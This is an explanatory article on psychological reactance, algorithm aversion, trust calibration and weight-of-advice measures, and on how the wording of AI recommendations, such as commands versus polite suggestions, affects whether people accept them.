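# How reactance and loss of control affect acceptance of AI recommendations

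## What reactance, perceived control and reliance mean

Many people now take recommendations from AI, such as a route from a navigation app, a film from a streaming service, or a suggested diagnosis on a hospital screen. People sometimes reject good advice because they doubt it, dislike the pressure that seems to come with it, or feel that following it would hand their decision to a machine. Psychologists call the reaction to pressure reactance and have studied it since the 1960s. Automation researchers have separately studied when people rely on machines and when they should.

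*Trust Us* (Wisniewski, Ting and Matzen, 2024) describes a driver on the usual motorway route to work when an accident blocks every lane ahead. The navigation system, which can forecast traffic, correctly suggests the next exit, because anyone who stays on the motorway will be late. In the paper's account, the driver stays on the motorway, expecting the usual road to be quick, perhaps because it was quick last time, and the detour to be slow.

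The same refusal could have other causes. The driver may have seen the app choose a bad route last month and given up on it. This would be algorithm aversion, which means refusing an algorithm that performs better than the alternative, especially after seeing it err. Some people show the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, and give advice more weight because they believe it comes from an algorithm. A voice repeating "take the next exit now" may also have irritated the driver into staying in lane, or the driver may simply like choosing the way to work. An observer would see the car pass the exit in every case, but improving the forecast or softening the tone does little if the driver's objection is to the other.

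### Brehm's theory of reactance

Jack Brehm set out reactance theory in 1966. He used "freedoms" to mean particular things that people believe they can do, think or feel. Reynolds-Tylus (2019) explains in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication* that people have a freedom only if they know about it and feel able to use it. A driver who knows only one road to work, for example, has no freedom of route to lose and should feel no reactance when an app picks that road. The freedom also has to matter, because Brehm expected reactance to grow with its importance. Reactance arises when something threatens the freedom by making it harder to exercise. In persuasion, the threat is usually the attempt to persuade. The term "freedom threat" refers to a person's perception that a message or system is trying to limit their choice. Reactance is the urge to restore the freedom, which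 follows that perception.

Brehm also distinguished threatening a freedom from eliminating it. Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Tread on Me*, give attempted influence as an example of a threat and an outright ban as an example of elimination. On that reading, an app that recommends an exit can only threaten the driver's freedom, while a car that steers itself off the motorway eliminates it.

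Eliminating a freedom may not always provoke more reactance than threatening it. *Rebels for a Reason* (Schumpe and Leander, 2025) points to research in which reactance was stronger just before a restriction took effect than afterwards. It connects this with Brehm's later work on motivation, which predicts that people make little effort towards a goal that has become impossible. Rosenberg and colleagues add that people who repeatedly fail to restore a freedom may stop feeling reactance and feel defeated instead. Users may therefore stop complaining about a system without having come to like it.

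An early experiment at Duke University separated the threat to freedom from the content of the advice. Sensenig and Brehm (1968), in *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, had women students rate, on a 31-point scale, whether federal aid to church-run schools should stop. Each student then expected to write five short essays, and believed that a partner in another room would choose which side both of them took. The experimenters supplied the partner's notes, which always assigned the side the student already favoured. The control group's note read "I'd prefer to agree with this if it's all right with you" (or "disagree", as her view required). The note for the other two groups read "I've decided we will both agree with this." One of these two groups expected the partner to choose the side for only the first essay, and the other expected the partner to choose for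 all five.

The control group moved 1.37 points further towards the opinion they held at the start of the session. Students who expected orders on all five essays moved 4.17 points away from theirs. Those who expected a single order moved 0.27 points away, which was not reliably different from the control group. Ratings of the note's sender hardly varied between groups, so dislike of a rude partner is a poor explanation. The experiment shows that people can back away from a position they already hold when someone else decides it for them, but it can't show how common this reaction is, because each group had 30 students, all from one university's introductory psychology classes.

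The boomerang effect is when people move away from a recommendation because it is a recommendation. For example, a driver might pass an exit because the app said to take it. Doing the opposite is the direct way to restore a freedom. Sensenig and Brehm thought such reversals would be unusual, because a message may also contain persuasive information or come from an expert, and people often care too little about an issue to defend their freedom over it. They expected reactance mostly to weaken a message's influence. A designer who looks only for users doing the opposite would therefore miss most reactance.

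People can also restore a freedom indirectly, often more easily. Reynolds-Tylus lists disparaging the source, denying that there is any threat, watching others do the discouraged thing, and exercising a related freedom. The driver might take the exit and arrive on time, but then give the app one star or switch off its speed warnings. Someone who accepts a recommendation can therefore still feel reactance and act on it later.

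The option under threat also tends to become more attractive. *The attractiveness of an eliminated choice alternative* (Brehm, Stires and colleagues, 1966) was an early study of this effect. Schumpe and Leander argue that when an action plainly damages one goal, it seems to serve a competing goal better, so a teenager who breaks the house rules finds the forbidden party more exciting. Similarly, the motorway may look better to the driver once the app has advised against it.

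### Measuring the reaction

Brehm did not think anyone could measure reactance directly, and for decades researchers inferred it from its supposed effects. When a message failed, or people did the opposite of what it urged, researchers often named reactance as the cause. This was nearly circular, because the failure was both what reactance was meant to explain and the evidence for it.

In 2005 the communication researchers James Price Dillard and Lijiang Shen tested four accounts of what reactance consists of: counterarguing alone, anger alone, both with separate effects on persuasion, or both so entangled that their effects can't be separated. They ran two experiments, one with messages about flossing and one about student drinking, and varied how strongly each message threatened the reader's freedom. The last account, known as the intertwined model, fitted best on both topics, and anger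 and negative thoughts contributed about equally. Reynolds-Tylus reports that the model also did better than a fifth account that later researchers tested, in which anger comes first and produces the counterarguments. A meta-analysis of 20 studies with 4,942 people supported the intertwined model too, and *Antecedents to psychological reactance* (2015) replicated it in a web experiment with 814 participants.

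To apply the model, researchers ask people how angry, irritated, annoyed and aggravated a message made them, each on a scale from 0 to 4. They also ask people to write down their thoughts while reading. Coders then discard the feelings and irrelevant remarks and count the remaining negative thoughts. Four separate items measure the freedom threat, with statements such as "The message tried to make a decision for me."

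Measuring threat separately is important for software. People get angry at messages for reasons unrelated to freedom, such as the bad grammar and poor fonts that Reynolds-Tylus mentions. Users of an AI system may be furious because it is slow or because its last answer was wrong. They would score high on anger and negative thoughts, and only the threat items would show that this was not reactance. *Polite But Boring?* (2026) measured both perceived threat and emotional reactance to compare styles of chatbot feedback.

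Brehm described reactance as a motive, but Schumpe and Leander point out that scales of anger and counterarguing have left open whether it is one. Someone can be angry and argumentative without particularly wanting the freedom back. The scales are still much better evidence of reactance than a rejected recommendation alone.

Trait reactance, a person's lasting tendency to react against pressure, is less well established. Rosenberg and colleagues describe an experiment in which a message calling COVID-19 vaccination mandatory produced more reactance than one calling it voluntary, but only among people who scored high on the trait. They also report doubts about the questionnaires used to measure it. The best known, the Hong Psychological Reactance Scale, has 14 items such as "I find contradicting others stimulating", and researchers disagree about how many things it measures.

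### Wanting control without feeling threatened

Reactance requires a real or imagined threat. Schumpe and Leander describe a general inclination to make one's own choices, which gives people a sense of autonomy and personal control. This inclination exists even when nobody is pressuring them, so a driver who plans every journey on a paper map may not be reacting against anything.

Perceived control is a person's sense that they can influence the outcome, whether or not they do. A driver may feel more in control because a navigation app has a setting to avoid toll roads, even if they never use it. Choosing that setting before the app calculates a route is an example of process control, the ability to influence how the AI reaches its answer. Dragging the finished route onto another road is an example of outcome control, the ability to change the answer after the AI has given it. Ignoring the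 route and driving a different one is an override, which replaces the AI's recommendation or action with the person's.

Sankaran, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Peoples' Perception of Autonomy and Reactance in Everyday AI Interactions*, measured perceived autonomy and reactance with separate sets of questions. The autonomy questions included whether the system let the user be in control. The 328 participants watched videos of someone using eight applications, among them a navigation system, a thermostat and a shopping site. Lower autonomy scores went with higher reactance scores, but the correlations ranged only from −0.40 to −0.53, so the two scores shared roughly 16% to 28% of their variance. Participants were judging how the user on screen might feel, so the figures are weaker evidence of how people respond to their own apps. Even so, a low score for control is a poor substitute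 for asking about reactance.

### Acceptance, trust and appropriate reliance

Acceptance means doing what the AI recommends, which is an observable behaviour, whereas trust is an attitude. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) provides the standard definition of trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In its model, beliefs about a system shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the system, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. An operator may trust an automatic controller but still leave it off because there is no time to engage it or because engaging it isn't worth the effort.

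People can trust one adviser much more than another without behaving measurably differently after talking to it. *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which participants divided a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Some first discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. Participants rated the chatbot's trustworthiness at 5.64 on a seven-point scale and the human advisers' at 4.35. Average donations were £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

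The similar donations do not mean that people ignored an adviser they trusted. When advisers named an amount, the chatbot and the humans both suggested about £36, so the two groups had little reason to donate different amounts. The chatbot also endorsed what people were planning to do in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for human advisers. An adviser can earn high ratings by agreeing with people, but agreement gives them no reason to change their plans. Trust ratings alone would have led us to expect a large advantage for the AI, but the donations did not show one.

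More acceptance also does not always mean better decisions. Appropriate reliance is accepting the AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The driver who passed the exit rejected advice that was right. Over-reliance is accepting advice that is wrong. For example, Lee and See describe how the navigation system of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned and the crew did not intervene, so the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. They also cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost some of the controllers' benefits.

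Lee and See's remedy is calibration, meaning that a person's trust should match what the system can do. They call trust that exceeds the system's ability overtrust, and trust that falls short of it distrust. Trust should also be specific, so a driver might reasonably believe a navigation app about accidents but doubt it about parking. Wisniewski and colleagues object that calibration covers only the driver's judgement of the app, when the driver is also judging the alternative. A driver who knows exactly how good the app is can still choose badly by misjudging the motorway they would otherwise take. Improving reliance may therefore mean showing people how their own plan is likely to turn out, as well as how reliable the system is.

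### Weight of advice

Acceptance is easy to count when advice is a simple choice, such as whether to take the exit. When it is a number, people often move only part of the way towards it. Researchers usually ask for a first estimate, show the advice and then ask for a final estimate, a procedure that *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations* describes for quantities such as calories and distances. The weight of advice is the share of the distance to the advice that the person moves:

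weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

Suppose the driver guesses that the motorway will take 40 minutes, the app forecasts 60, and the driver settles on 45. The weight of the advice is (45 − 40) / (60 − 40), or 0.25. A weight of 0 means the advice changed nothing, and 1 means the person adopted it completely. Kausel, Ventura and Bonaccio (2019), in *Paying due heed to others' opinions*, cite an average of about 0.3, below the 0.5 that would come from weighting both estimates equally. Bailey, Leon and colleagues (2022), in *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making*, pooled 129 datasets with 17,296 people and found that the only feature that independently predicted the weight was information suggesting how good the advice was.

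The formula can produce extreme values when the advice is close to the first estimate. If the app had forecast 41 minutes, the same final answer of 45 would give a weight of 5. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* (2020) gives a more extreme example, in which a first estimate of 5, advice of 5.001 and a final estimate of 5.1 produce a weight of 100. A few such values can distort an average. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero, so it cannot measure how advice affects people whose first estimate the AI confirmed.

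Researchers handle weights outside the range 0 to 1 in different ways, and the choice affects whether reactance is visible in the results. *Impact of sharing full versus averaged social information on social influence* kept weights between −1.05 and 2.05, which excluded 4.32% of the data. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) relied mainly on a single weight fitted across all rounds, which gave more influence to rounds with a wide gap between the advice and the first estimate. As a check, it also averaged individual weights after dropping rounds with gaps of less than five units and truncating the remaining weights to between 0 and 1. Both of its methods rule out negative weights. A driver who hears "60 minutes" and revises a guess of 40 down to 35 has a weight of −0.25, which indicates a boomerang effect. Truncation changes that weight to 0, the same as for someone who ignored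 the advice.

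## Finding out why people reject a recommendation

Suppose the ordering software at a bakery recommends baking 80 loaves tomorrow, and the manager bakes 120. The manager may have felt ordered about because the message read "You must bake 80 loaves", which would be a freedom threat. The manager may distrust the software because last Friday's forecast was so low that the shop sold out by noon. After ten years in the job, the manager may have more confidence in their own estimate. The manager may know about a street festival tomorrow that the software didn't take into account. Or the manager may have been too busy to work out whether 80 was sensible, and baked the usual number.

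*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) lists remedies that researchers have tried for algorithm aversion, including giving people a choice of training algorithm, presenting the algorithm as one that considers individual characteristics, letting people adjust its forecasts, and making the model easier to understand. To choose sensibly among these remedies, a designer needs to know why people reject the recommendations.

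### After a visible mistake

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, tested whether seeing a forecasting model make mistakes drives people away from it. In the first of their five studies, 361 people acted as admissions officers and predicted how well real MBA students had done compared with their classmates. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same kind of data. The researchers randomly assigned people to make 15 practice forecasts and see the true results, watch the model make 15, do both, or skip the practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would decide a bonus of up to $10, with one choice covering all ten forecasts that counted.

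The model was more accurate in every study. Human forecasts had 15–29% more error on the student task and 90–97% more on a second task, ranking US states by their number of airline passengers. Yet people who had watched the model perform were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. Those who saw both sets of forecasts were among the least likely to choose the model, even though 83% of them saw it do better. The size of the effect varied. Based on the reported test statistics, the correlation between seeing both forecasters and rejecting the model was about 0.38 in the first study, but only about 0.15 in the largest, which used the airline task and had 1,036 participants.

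People judged the model's mistakes more harshly than their own. In the first study, the two groups that had not seen the model perform rated their confidence in it at 3.04 and 3.17 on a five-point scale, compared with 2.49 and 2.63 in the two groups that had. Confidence in their own forecasts stayed between 2.47 and 2.70 in all four groups, although their mistakes were larger than the model's.

Unrealistic expectations may be part of the reason. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly right, and it got 6 right. But people in every group also thought the model was more likely than they were to make a perfect forecast, so a demand for perfection can't explain why they preferred their own forecasts. Among the individuals in that study who believed this, 63% bet on the model if they had not seen it perform and 55% if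 they had.

A wish to stay in control can't explain all of it either. In the last study, 354 people chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's, so they gave up the decision either way. Seeing the model perform still made them less likely to choose it. If refusals at the bakery rise after the model gets a Friday wrong, the mistake is a more likely cause than reactance.

Explaining why a system makes mistakes can reduce the trust it loses by making them. In *The role of trust in automation reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) ran three studies in which students judged whether slides of army terrain contained a camouflaged soldier, with help from an automated aid. The students thought the aid trustworthy at first. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even reliable aids unless the researchers had explained why the aid might err. The explanation also made students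 rely on the aid more.

The explanation increased trust even when the aid was too unreliable to justify it, so people accepted more recommendations without necessarily judging better when to rely on it. A more useful explanation would help people predict the aid's errors. For example, if the bakery's manager knows that the software forecasts badly on public holidays, they can ignore it on those days and follow it on others.

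### Confidence in one's own judgement

Many people start out favouring algorithms. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked 202 people to guess a man's weight from a photograph. Everyone received the same advice, 163 pounds, one pound below the truth. Some read that it came from an algorithm, others that it came from people in an earlier experiment. The average weight of advice was 0.45 for the algorithm and 0.30 for the people. Similar experiments found 0.37 and 0.21 for predicting the chart positions of songs, and 0.38 and 0.26 for predicting romantic attraction. The researchers also showed the romantic-attraction experiment to 119 academics, who on average predicted the opposite result.

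These findings fit the earlier ones better than the two titles suggest. Logg and colleagues gave people no information about how accurate the algorithm had been. In Dietvorst and colleagues' studies, people without that information either preferred the model or had no clear preference. As Logg and colleagues point out, other researchers have cited the 2015 paper as evidence of a general aversion to algorithms, but its finding was about people who had seen an algorithm err.

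The two teams also measured different things. Logg and colleagues mostly compared one adviser with another and let people move part of the way towards the advice. Dietvorst and colleagues usually made people choose between the model's forecasts and their own. Someone who moves 45% of the way towards an algorithm's estimate might still keep their own if forced to choose. Even the people who "appreciated" the algorithm moved less than halfway towards an almost perfect answer. Logg and colleagues also truncated the weights people gave the advice to between 0 and 1, so their averages would not show a boomerang effect, where people move away from the advice.

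One of their experiments used the airline task to find out how much a person's own judgement matters. When people chose between the algorithm's estimate and another participant's, 88% chose the algorithm. When the alternative was their own estimate, 66% did. Both groups had about the same confidence in the algorithm (3.80 and 3.72 out of 5), so the drop had little to do with the algorithm. It may reflect people's greater confidence in their own estimates than in a stranger's (2.86 against 2.53). But people may also have wanted to keep the decision for themselves, and the experiment did not measure perceived control.

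One of Dietvorst and colleagues' studies separates confidence from control more cleanly by varying how participants were paid. All 206 participants had seen both their own forecasts and the model's. Some could earn money for any forecast within 20 percentiles of the truth, while the rest had a stricter target or a payment that depended on their average error. People with the easy target were more confident in their own forecasts (3.20 versus 2.67) but about equally confident in the model. They also chose the model less often, though the difference from the group with the stricter target fell just short of statistical significance. Everyone had the same control over the decision, so control can't explain the result.

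Professional experience can have a similar effect. Logg and colleagues gave the same estimation and forecasting questions to 70 US national security professionals and 301 members of the public. The professionals gave little weight to advice from people or algorithms, which suggests they were reluctant to take advice in general. When the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's, even though the advice on one of the three forecasting questions was badly wrong.

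Telling people that the AI is better may not be enough to make them rely on it. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) describes earlier experiments with the soldier slides in which students learned how many errors they and the aid had made. Among those who learned that the aid had done far better, 81% still chose to base a reward on their own decisions. In one of the experiments, 23% of participants justified ignoring the aid by writing that they trusted it less than themselves. These students had seen the aid's answer only after giving their own. In a similar study that showed the aid's answer first, people were more likely to err by following it than by ignoring it. A high refusal rate under one arrangement therefore doesn't reliably predict the rate under another.

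### Cases that seem special

People also reject advice because they think a general rule can't handle the particular case. *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis of 163 studies with 82,078 people, found that people preferred AI to humans by 0.27 standard deviations when they saw AI as more capable and saw no need for personalisation. When either condition failed, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. The paper uses these two conditions to explain the conflicting results across studies.

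On average, people preferred humans to AI when personalisation seemed necessary, even if AI seemed more capable. The supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?* gives this preference as 0.43 standard deviations in an analysis that excludes eight extreme results. Improving the accuracy of a medical recommendation may therefore do little to persuade a patient who believes that their body is unusual. But these averages combine very different studies. Even under the conditions that favour AI, the supplement's 80% prediction interval runs from −0.14 to 0.67, so a new study could still find a slight preference for humans.

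This may not apply to current systems, because the newest articles in the meta-analysis date from 2022, before most people had used a chatbot such as ChatGPT. Appreciation was also stronger in people's attitudes than in their behaviour, so a survey may overstate how readily people accept recommendations.

A second large meta-analysis suggests that aversion is fading. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, combined 440 results from 76,142 people over two decades and found an average preference against AI of 0.21 standard deviations. The effect was close to zero in the most recent years, particularly when people judged AI's competence or performance, and it was smaller in more realistic studies. Zehnle and colleagues found the most negative responses to robots, whereas *AI aversion or appreciation?* found stronger appreciation for robots than for algorithms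 without a body. Their overall findings are closer, and neither meta-analysis supports assuming that people will reject advice simply because it comes from AI.

How special a case seems depends partly on what the advice is about. Dietvorst and colleagues asked participants to compare the model with a human forecaster on a scale from 1 (the model was much better) to 5 (the human was much better). For treating students individually, the averages were 3.60 and 3.48 in two studies, which favoured the human. For treating states individually, they were 2.94 and 2.89, close to the midpoint. Ratings for detecting exceptions differed in a similar way. People answered these questions after choosing a forecaster, so the ratings can't show that their beliefs caused their choice.

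Sometimes the belief is correct. The festival may bring in another 40 customers, and a manager who overrules the forecast for that reason is relying on it appropriately. The designer can check whether such exceptions are justified by comparing past ones with actual sales. If the manager's changes usually improved the forecast, the software needs a way to take in local events. If they usually made it worse, the manager may need to see how the forecast already accounts for local conditions.

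People sometimes reject a recommendation without objecting to the advice, because weighing it takes effort, especially when recommendations arrive often. *A Framework of Automation Use* includes this "cognitive overhead" among the influences on whether people use automation. The busy manager who bakes the usual number might have followed the forecast if checking it had taken ten seconds.

### Questionnaires for detecting reactance

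Researchers normally measure reactance straight after a person has seen a message. In *Reactance to Social Authority in Entertainment-Education Media*, Vandormael, Adam and colleagues (2021) describe a short questionnaire for a trial of a video about eating less sugar. It covers threat to freedom, anger, negative thoughts and trait reactance, with answers on five-point scales. A designer can adapt the questions by replacing "the message" with the name of the system.

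| What the questions measure | Sample items |
|---|---|
| Freedom threat | "The message threatened my freedom to choose." "The message tried to pressure me." |
| Anger | "This message makes me feel irritated." "This message makes me feel aggravated." |
| Negative thoughts | "The thoughts I had while watching this video were mostly unfavorable." |
| Trait reactance (Hong scale) | "I consider advice from others to be an intrusion." "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me." |

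Vandormael and colleagues planned to recruit 4,000 people, so they measured negative thoughts with three rating questions instead of asking people to write their thoughts down. Ratings are quicker to collect and need no coders. Written thoughts are more useful for diagnosis, though, because people can raise things that the researcher did not ask about. A rating of how "unfavorable" a thought was would not show that the manager was thinking about a festival. Researchers can give everyone the rating questions and ask a smaller group to write down their thoughts as well.

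The trait questions came from an 11-item version of the Hong scale. It is best to ask them before people use the system, so that annoyance with a recommendation doesn't affect the answers. A high score can't show that reactance caused a particular refusal, because someone who dislikes being told what to do may also have noticed a mistake in the recommendation.

The Salzburger State Reactance Scale uses ten items to measure a person's reaction in the moment. Unlike the questions above, it includes items about aggressive intentions. *Recognition and Resistance as Dual Pathways in Self-Relevant Advertising*, which adapted the scale for advertisements, gives the example "I wanted to oppose the person who tried to influence me." That item needs rewriting for software because it refers to a person.

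Researchers have also built a reactance scale for human–computer interaction. It has four questions about anger, four about antipathy towards the system and five about whether people felt their autonomy was threatened. The questions need little rewording for a new product, but they use fairly strong language, so the scale may miss mild irritation, which is probably what most software provokes.

### Telling the causes apart

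Asking users why they refused is an easy way to begin, but people give their reasons after deciding and may not know what influenced them. Changing one feature at a time gives stronger evidence. To test for reactance, the bakery's designer could show some managers "You must bake 80 loaves tomorrow" and others "The forecast for tomorrow is 80 loaves. The decision is yours." If managers accept the second version more often and report lower freedom-threat scores, reactance is probably part of the problem. If acceptance rises but the threat scores stay the same, the new wording is working in some other way. Both versions need the same number and the same evidence for it. Adding "probably" to the softer version, for example, would also make the forecast seem less certain, so the designer could not tell which change had mattered.

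To test whether visible mistakes lead managers to reject forecasts, the designer should compare managers who saw a forecast fail with managers who had used the software for just as long without seeing a failure. Matching the length of use matters because acceptance could fall over time for many other reasons, including boredom. To test whether managers reject forecasts because they are confident in their own judgement, the designer could ask them for an estimate, and how sure they are of it, before they see the forecast, and could also present some of the advice as a colleague's. A manager may reject a forecast for several reasons at once, so finding one does not rule out the others.

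| Cause of refusal | Pattern that reveals it | What to try |
|---|---|---|
| Freedom threat | Softer wording raises acceptance and lowers freedom-threat scores while the content stays fixed. | Remove commands and acknowledge the user's choice. |
| A witnessed error | Refusal rises after a visible mistake, but not among similar users who did not see it. | Explain why the error happened and when to expect others. |
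| Confidence in one's own judgement | Refusal is highest when users are surest of their own answer, and they discount human advice too. | Show how the user's own past decisions turned out, and check that this helps. |
| A belief that the case is special | Refusals cluster in unusual cases, and users mention facts that the AI lacks. | Let the AI take in those facts, or show that it already has. |
| The effort of weighing advice | Refusal rises when users are busy, and falls when the same advice is quicker to check. | Give less advice, and make it easier to check. |

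## Choosing how the recommendation is worded

If the bakery's managers feel ordered about, the obvious remedy is to stop giving orders and acknowledge that they decide. Rewording a message takes little effort, and many experiments show that forceful language annoys people. It is less clear how much gentler wording increases acceptance, though the averages suggest a small gain. Careless softening can also make good evidence sound weak.

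### What forceful language does on average

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Words that trigger*, combined 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants in total, and catalogued the language researchers had used to make messages threatening. According to Petrova (2026), in *Forceful language makes people resist health advice*, forceful versions used words such as "must" and "have to", absolute claims, exclamation marks, and explicit statements that the reader had no choice. Gentler versions used words such as "could" and "consider".

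The results broadly fitted the expected sequence, in which forceful language threatens people's freedom, the threat causes reactance, and reactance weakens persuasion. *Pushing Reactance Theory* (Zhou, Li and Dillard, 2025) tested the order of threat and reactance in a web experiment with 955 people and found that placing threat before reactance explained the data better than the alternatives. But Ma and colleagues' results varied widely between studies, and Petrova reports that the link from reactance to persuasion was fairly weak. The number of threatening features in a message did not predict how strongly people reacted, so deleting two of the three "musts" on a screen may make no difference.

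*Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025) uses 33 studies from 2005 to 2024 to estimate the strength of these links. It reports correlations (r), which run from −1 to 1, with 0 meaning no linear relationship. Forceful language raised reactance compared with gentler language (r = .20). The correlation was .21 for anger alone and .17 for negative thoughts. If half the participants see each version, a correlation of .20 is a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations between the groups. That is a real difference, but many people who read the forceful version will still be calmer than many who read the gentle one.

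The same meta-analysis found no difference in reactance between messages about gains and messages about losses (r = −.02), although this result was based on only 12 estimates. Telling a manager that baking 80 loaves would save £40 should annoy them about as much as saying that baking 120 would waste £40.

Anger and persuasion had a correlation of −.23. Multiplying the two links gives a rough estimate of how much persuasion forceful language costs by making people angry:

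(language to anger) × (anger to persuasion) = 0.21 × (−0.23) ≈ −0.05

This effect is small. If half of all managers accept the forecast overall, a correlation of −.05 would mean that about 47 or 48 in every 100 accept the forceful version and 52 or 53 accept the gentle one. The same calculation for negative thoughts, which had a correlation of −.18 with persuasion, gives about −.03. Adding the two results would count much of the effect twice, because anger and negative thoughts overlap heavily.

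The multiplication assumes that anger causes the loss of persuasion. People who already disagree with a message are likely both to get angry at it and to reject it, which would make the true effect of anger weaker than −.23. *Strong correlational but no causal evidence* gives some reason to doubt the assumption, because its messages about the scientific consensus on vaccination raised reactance, but the researchers found no evidence that reactance was related to changes in attitudes or intentions.

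The calculation also assumes that two averages from partly different studies describe the same kinds of people and messages. It includes only the effect of wording through anger. A blunt message might also be less persuasive for other reasons, for instance because it gives no reasons, or more persuasive because it sounds confident.

Small effects are normal in message design. In *Message Design Choices Don't Make Much Difference to Persuasiveness*, O'Keefe and Hoeken (2021) reviewed 1,149 studies of 30 design choices, including whether to tell a story and whether to mention opposing arguments. The typical average difference was about r = .10. They also calculated prediction intervals, the range in which a new study's result should fall. These included both positive and negative values even after they specified the conditions in more detail, so the wording that does better on average may still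 do worse with a particular designer's users.

A small effect can still be worth having because the bakery's software sends a forecast every day. Petrova reports the researchers' concern that repeated bossy messages could build a general resistance to advice.

### Commands, polite suggestions and staged slips

One experiment with a chatbot found far larger differences than these averages predict. *Polite But Boring?* asked 158 people in the United States to imagine themselves in everyday situations. In one, they had learned that they had high blood pressure, had resolved to eat better, and now wanted fast food. Participants told the chatbot what they intended to do, and the language model GPT-4o wrote a one- or two-sentence reply to try to change their minds.

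Each participant saw one of three styles. The direct chatbot named the wrong behaviour and the right one, as in "You should not use a hosepipe." The polite chatbot made an indirect suggestion, sometimes after the words "I respect your choice". The "verbal leakage" chatbot imitated a slip of the tongue that revealed disapproval. For example, it began to call a television "less necessary", corrected itself with "I mean", and then suggested looking for something cheaper.

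| Measure | Direct | Polite | Verbal leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom threat (1–7) | 2.75 | 2.00 | 2.83 |
| Anger (1–7) | 2.45 | 1.73 | 2.39 |
| Surprise (1–7) | 2.26 | 1.87 | 2.52 |
| Rated persuasiveness (1–7) | 2.62 | 3.44 | 3.00 |
| Answers describing a changed decision | 11% | 33% | 22% |
| Answers describing no effect on intentions | 52% | 27% | 40% |

The polite chatbot was the least threatening, provoked the least anger and was the most persuasive. The direct one sometimes had a boomerang effect, making people want to do the opposite of what it advised. One participant wanted to stay up watching television "just to spite the algorithm", despite knowing that its advice was correct. Still, the direct chatbot's average threat score was 2.75 out of 7, so the average participant disagreed that even this chatbot had threatened their freedom.

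The direct and polite styles differed in rated persuasiveness by 0.81 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about .38, while the estimate from the meta-analysis was .05 in size. Much of the discrepancy probably comes from what each figure measures. Participants in the chatbot experiment rated how convincing a message was, and people may call a rude message unconvincing partly because they dislike it. Nobody had to give up a real meal or television, so even the answers about changed decisions describe what people thought they would do in an imagined situation. The statistical test on those answers also treated each person's two scenarios as if they came from different people, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

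The direct style was also an unusually blunt baseline. GPT-4o was told that it need not give reasons in this style, but was not told this for the other styles. One polite message recommended vegetables and grains because they "could be a healthier option", while the direct messages just issued corrections. Explanations may therefore account for some of the apparent benefit of politeness.

Anger can't account for most of the difference in persuasiveness if the meta-analysis's link between anger and persuasion (−.23) holds for chatbots. The direct style raised anger by 0.70 standard deviations over the polite one, or about r = .33. Multiplying that by −.23 gives a loss in persuasiveness of only about .08.

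Participants called the polite chatbot "bland" and "generic", one expected to forget its message, and others found it patronising. All three styles scored about the same for making people stop and think, so the politer wording seems to have reduced irritation without making people pay more attention.

The staged slips provoked as much threat and anger as direct commands, yet participants rated them as more persuasive, so reducing the perceived threat to freedom is evidently not the only way to persuade people. Some participants enjoyed being teased by a "sarcastic friend", while others felt ashamed or doubted the chatbot's competence. Humour seems to carry a similar risk. In a vaccination experiment, *Two Sides of the Same Quip* (2025) found that a humorous appeal reduced reactance to the extent that people found it funny, but also increased it in another way.

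A designer should be wary of copying the slips, because the hesitation is fake. The bakery's manager might hear "um" as a sign of doubt about the forecast, even though the forecast is no less certain than usual. *Polite But Boring?* also cites research in which apparent leaks of a robot's intentions could trigger reactance if people saw them as manipulative.

Participants rated the direct chatbot, which phrased its advice as commands, less persuasive on public matters such as voting or saving water than on their own diet, sleep or spending (2.39 against 2.84). One felt that it "had no place" pushing people to vote. Some people want a firmer tone, though. *Polite But Boring?* describes an exercise robot that made people work harder when it was impolite, and suggests asking users at the start whether they prefer a "coach" or an "assistant". Users who choose a blunt adviser could find its bluntness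 less of an imposition.

Hashemi (2025), in *Enhancing AI Conversational Agents for Effective Advice-Giving*, varied how directly a chatbot gave advice and whether the advice matched the user's earlier preferences. Directness by itself made no difference, but advice that matched those preferences lowered reactance and made people more willing to follow it. In a separate experiment, formal language also made people more willing to follow advice, apparently because it seemed less imposing. Dressing the chatbot's avatar formally had no effect.

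An adviser can provoke less reactance by recommending what people already wanted, just as the chatbot in Maier and colleagues' experiment earned high trust while endorsing most people's plans. If the manager wants to bake 120 loaves, a forecast of 120 will be welcome, but 40 loaves may go stale if only 80 sell. A more useful way to apply the finding about preferences is to show how the recommendation serves a goal the user has stated. For example, the software could explain that baking 80 loaves fits the manager's own target for reducing waste.

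### Telling people that they are free to refuse

A speaker can make a blunt request and still acknowledge the other person's choice by adding a few words at the end. In *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance*, Guéguen and Pascual (2000) had assistants ask people for money, sometimes adding that the person was free to accept or refuse. The extra words increased compliance. The technique became popular, and PsyBlog's *The One (Really Easy) Persuasion Technique Everyone Should Know* recommended it based on 42 studies with 22,000 people.

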